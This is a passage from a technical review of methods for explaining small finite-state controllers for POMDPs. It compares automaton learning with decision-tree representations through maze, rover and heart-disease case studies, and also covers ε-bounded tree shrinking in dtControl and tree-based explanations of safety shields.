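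Lexpop produced controllers with 3 to 20 nodes for seven models of 4,800 to 520,000 states. It clearly beat the loop of Storm and PAYNT on five of them. On the largest, a drone model, its controller reached the goal with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the loop. On *network-3-8-20*, where the 2024 learner and PAYNT had both timed out, it found a three-node controller with a cost of 7.70, compared with 10.45 for the loop's controller and 11.91 for Storm's strategy in the 2024 paper.

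Hudák and colleagues did not run the 2024 learner, and they worked under different conditions, using a Ryzen 7 7840U processor with 32 GB of memory, a 30-minute limit and averages over ten runs. The two papers share only two models, *network-3-8-20* and *rocks-16*. On *rocks-16*, the older method does better. Its base version produced a two-node controller with a cost of 44.0 in 34 seconds, while Lexpop's better controller has three nodes and a cost of 48.70, and took around 25 to 30 minutes. The loop achieved a lower cost than both, at 36.91.

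## Whether a small automaton explains a strategy, tested on a maze, a rover and a heart patient

On 17 of the 28 benchmarks where learning finished, no version of the automaton performs better than Storm's strategy. The only reason to prefer the automaton there is that it is smaller and may be easier to understand.

Bork and colleagues have good grounds for this claim. More than 80% of their automata have fewer than ten nodes, and more than half have fewer than four. Their structure is deterministic, so a reader can trace any run through the drawing. Heuristic 1 introduces random actions, but according to the paper these occur only in a few sink nodes, which the automaton never leaves, and do not make it harder to explain. The claim is strongest for the four-cell robot, whose automaton has one node and three rules and needs no explanation beyond "right on b, down on y".

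### What the drawing leaves out

The robot has only three observations that need a rule, but many strategies have hundreds or thousands. A drawing of the automaton then leaves out most of the strategy, as Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, including Křetínský, point out in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024). Each node has a table behind it with an action for every observation, and a single arrow between two nodes may stand for a huge number of observations. A reader can see that the automaton changes node but not why. The researchers consider the arrows the more serious problem, because the tables behind them are even larger and earlier research had dealt only with the actions. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) repeated the objection in a short version of the paper at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

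They measured these tables for automata learned by the 2024 method. The table below gives six examples, with the sizes of the decision trees they propose instead.

| Model | Automaton nodes | Action rows | Action tree nodes | Transition rows | Transition tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *network-prio-2-8-20* | 1 | 4,896 | 429 | 4,912 | 1 |
| *rocks-16* | 2 | 2,621 | 826 | 2,774 | 4 |
| *refuel-06* | 3 | 71 | 75 | 89 | 19 |
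| *refuel-20* | 4 | 194 | 196 | 227 | 22 |
| *hallway2* | 16 | 317 | 262 | 317 | 206 |
| *problem-storm-extended* | 61 | 246 | 65 | 247 | 63 |

The automaton for *network-prio-2-8-20* has a single node, which makes it as easy to explain as an automaton can be by the 2024 measure. But that node has 4,896 action rows, nearly one for each of the model's 4,909 observations.

The objection matters less for simple models. Half of the 34 benchmark models have fewer than ten different observations, so a drawing that shows every rule may still be readable.

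### Two trees in every node

Azeem and colleagues keep the nodes and replace the tables with decision trees. Each node gets two trees, one for the action and one for the next node. This works best if an observation consists of separate features, such as a position, a battery level and sensor readings, because each question in a tree can then be about one feature.

The algorithm builds a tree by finding the question that splits a table's rows into the two most uniform groups. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of rows with a given action. It keeps splitting until every group has zero entropy, which means all its rows have the same action. The trees therefore reproduce the tables exactly, and the strategy keeps its value.

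The paper's example is a maze with a corridor along the top and three passages leading down from its left end, middle and right end. Cheese lies at the bottom of the middle passage, and a trap lies at the bottom of each of the other two. A mouse starts at a random place in one of the passages and senses only the directions in which it can move. All cells in the passages look alike to it and are coloured blue. In the corridor, the left end is green, the right end cyan, the middle junction white, and the two cells between the junction and the ends yellow.

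The automaton has two nodes. In the first, the mouse goes up on blue and left on yellow or cyan. When the mouse sees green or white, the automaton moves to the second node, where the mouse goes right on green or yellow and down on white or blue.

A mouse that starts in the right-hand passage goes up to cyan, then left through yellow to white, where the automaton changes node and the mouse goes down to the cheese. From the left-hand passage, it goes up to green, where the automaton changes node, then right through yellow to white, and down. From the middle passage, it reaches white directly. The automaton needs the second node because the correct move on yellow depends on which side the mouse came from, and because on blue the mouse has to go up before it reaches the junction and down afterwards.

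In the table, the rule for yellow in the first node is "0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0: left", with one digit for each of seven features. The tree for that node has only two questions. If the mouse can go left, it goes left. If it can't go left but can go down, it goes up. If it can do neither, it is not in the maze yet, and the action INIT puts it there.

The second of these rules is correct but odd. No tree in the example contains the question of whether the mouse can go up, and Azeem and colleagues conclude that this feature plays no role in the decisions. But in the first node, the mouse goes up in exactly those cells where it can. A tree with the rule "go up if you can, otherwise left if you can" would be just as small and accurate, and most people would find it more natural. The questions in a tree can therefore pick out the right action without being the reason for it.

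### How much the trees save

For the automata from the 2024 method, the action tables have on average 1.66 times as many rows as the trees have nodes, and the transition tables 5.54 times as many. Three of the 29 automata raise the second average because they have only one node, so they never change node and their transition tree is a single leaf. Without these three, the average is about 3.8.

The trees for the actions are at least as large as the tables on 7 of the 29 automata. On *refuel-06*, the trees have 75 nodes, compared with 71 table rows, although only 36 of those nodes are questions and the rest are answers. On *refuel-20*, one of the 2024 method's successes, a drawing of the base version shows four nodes, but describing all its actions takes 196 tree nodes.

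The trees are most useful on *rocks-16*. Its two transition trees have four nodes in total, only enough for one question. From that question, the reader can see exactly when the automaton changes node, which would be very hard to find in a table of 2,774 rows.

The number of nodes in an automaton can be a misleading guide to how easy its strategy is to understand. *problem-storm-extended* has the largest base automaton in the 2024 results, with 61 nodes, but its 61 action trees contain two questions in total and its transition trees contain one. In nearly every node, the agent takes the same action whatever it observes and the automaton moves to the next node, so the automaton does little more than count steps. The automaton for *network-prio-2-8-20* has a single node, but that node's action tree has 214 questions.

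### A rover that goes in circles

Even small trees can take the reader some work to understand. In another case study by Azeem and colleagues, a rover has to cross a six-by-six grid from the north-west corner to the south-east corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. It starts with 8 units of fuel and uses one for each move. The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes takes it two cells instead of one. The rover senses walls, a rough fuel level and whether it is at a refuelling station, but not its position. It can refuel in the starting corner and at a second station in cell (3,3).

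The controller comes from a modified version of Storm, not from the 2024 learner. It has five nodes, 50 action rows and 555 transition rows. The trees reduce the action rows to 39 tree nodes and the transition rows to 45. The trees for the first node show directly that the rover goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall, and that it refuels whenever it can. After the rover refuels at (3,3), the automaton changes node, and the rover goes south to the edge of the grid and then east to its goal.

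Azeem and colleagues still had to work out that these rules mean "we are going in circles". The rover circles because the second station is two cells south and two cells east of the start, and it lands there only if it slips on both of its first two moves. Otherwise it returns to the corner, refuels and tries again. No tree could show this, because the slipping is part of the model, not the strategy.

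In every case study, Křetínský and his co-authors could easily turn the trees into a few English sentences that described the strategy completely. Finding an intuitive explanation took manual effort, and with the original tables they could not find one at all. They therefore call the trees a first technical step towards an explanation. They judged the result by whether it led to an "aha, now I see" moment, a test they admit is subjective.

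### A heart patient and a random treatment

The heart-disease case is a more direct test of the 2024 method, because Azeem and colleagues learned the automaton using that method with its default settings. A patient with chest pain may have coronary artery disease, a reduced blood supply to the heart, or nothing serious. The doctor can't observe the disease, only symptoms and the results of an EKG, a stress test or an angiogram. The possible treatments are medication, bypass surgery and the less invasive angioplasty. Tests, treatments and waiting all have a cost, and treating the patient without a proper diagnosis costs more.

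The automaton has four nodes, and the first is easy to follow. The doctor starts with an EKG and, depending on the result, orders more tests or prescribes medication. An invasive procedure follows only if the stress test is positive. A cardiologist could compare these rules with normal practice.

The cut-offs introduce random choices between procedures in the later nodes. Azeem and colleagues found these choices hard to interpret and concluded that a human would have to step in to make more rational decisions.

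This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 claim that randomisation in a few sink nodes does not hinder explanation. Once a patient's case reaches such a node, every later decision may be random. Whether that matters depends on how many cases end there, which Storm could calculate for any automaton.

Azeem and colleagues suggest that the probabilities can serve as a hint, so angioplasty would be the preferred treatment if the automaton gives it a higher probability than medication. But Heuristic 1 sets these probabilities by counting how many transitions already have each action, so a high probability does not mean that patients do better with that treatment. Probabilities taken from Storm's crude fallback strategies are not much better as medical advice.

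### Is smaller easier to understand?

Azeem and colleagues measure the explainability of individual trees by their size, citing work by Verma and Shah on human-robot interaction in support. They rely on case studies for whole strategies with memory. Neither they nor Bork and colleagues tested whether other people understood the results.

Their own work gives a reason to doubt size as a measure of explainability. Storm builds some of its controllers by adding nodes one at a time, working backwards from the goal, and each node can jump to any node added before it. With ten nodes, there can be 45 jumps to describe. Azeem and colleagues replace each jump with a series of single steps back, which leaves only 18 transitions. On average, this makes the transition trees 16.4 times smaller than the tables, instead of 13.5 times. But the reader now has to follow several steps instead of one jump, so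 the smaller version may be harder to understand.

In experiments, people have found decision trees easier to use than neural networks. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants made decisions with the help of a tree, a list of rules or a neural network. They rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and finished five tasks faster with them. In a similar study with two driving tasks, described in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), participants worked out a strategy's output faster and more accurately from a tree, or from the same rules written as a paragraph, than from a neural network.

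We can learn little about the 2024 automata from these results. They show that people do better with trees than with networks, but not that small trees help them more than large ones, and the trees did not come with an automaton that switches between them. Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explaining a sequence of decisions raises problems that explaining a single decision does not. For example, it is easy to explain each of the rover's moves but not the circle they make.

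A suitable experiment could be adapted from *ReShap* (2026), in which 50 people saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and had to infer which action the tree would give. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and trust in the tree. The new version could show people a sequence of observations and an automaton with either tables or trees in its nodes, and ask them for the next action.

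### Smaller trees with a limit on the loss

Křetínský's group has since extended its tree-learning tool for MDPs in *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026). The user chooses ε, and the tool builds a much smaller tree whose value differs from the optimum by at most ε.

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting an obstacle. Whichever way it tries to move, it slides south instead with probability 0.1. The previous version of the tool represents the optimal strategy with a tree of 33 nodes. The new version first leaves out states where no decision is needed, such as those the robot never reaches, which reduces the tree to 21 nodes without any loss. If the user accepts a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success, 5 nodes are enough. With the 5-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right until it reaches the side,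 then down. This is slightly worse than the optimum because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up.

The tool keeps the loss within ε in two ways. For each state, it calculates the difference between the highest and lowest probability of reaching the goal from there. If the difference is less than ε, even the worst decisions from that state onwards would lower this probability by less than ε, so the tree can ignore the state. These losses do not add up along a run, because the difference at the first ignored state already includes any loss from later decisions. The tool also tries riskier cuts, such as removing questions near the bottom of the tree. Storm then calculates the value of the new tree, and the tool rejects the cut if the loss exceeds ε.

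With ε = 0.01, the trees have at most 15 nodes on 30 of 38 benchmarks, and only one node on 18 of those. Some trees shrink without any loss. For one mutual exclusion protocol, the tree shrinks from 171,373 nodes to one, because the process under study can still reach its goal with certainty whatever the scheduler does.

The 2024 heuristics have no such limit. On the benchmark *network*, Heuristic 2 reduces the automaton from five nodes to four and the reward from 160.09 to 76.96. A user who computes all three versions can reject this result, but can't ask for the smallest automaton that loses at most 1% of the reward. A limit relative to the optimum can't be enforced for POMDPs in general, but Bork and colleagues could have used Storm to enforce one relative to the original strategy.

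Kinská and colleagues also make more cautious claims about automata than those in the 2024 paper. Some goals require memory even in an MDP, such as picking up a package and then delivering it. For these, the tool produces an automaton and learns a tree over pairs of state and node, as the first *dtControl* paper had proposed. But the node numbers are arbitrary and may change from run to run, so a reader learns nothing from a question such as "is the node number at most 2?" Kinská and colleagues note that some researchers regard automata as explainable, but call this "disputable" for more complex goals. They suggest giving each node a meaning derived from the goal, such as "waiting for a request".

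Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, another paper co-written by Křetínský, show the user only the currently relevant part of an explanation. They explain a shield, a program that stops a learning agent from taking overly risky actions. One tree sorts all states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. A second tree covers only situations like the current one and gives the actions the shield allows. If the user asks why the shield blocked an action, a third tree shows how that action could lead to an accident. For a simulated car on a three-lane highway, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree for it has 555 nodes. The first of the new trees has 57 nodes, and trees of the second kind average about 45. Rieder and colleagues also use tree size as their measure of explainability, and they leave a user study to future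 work.
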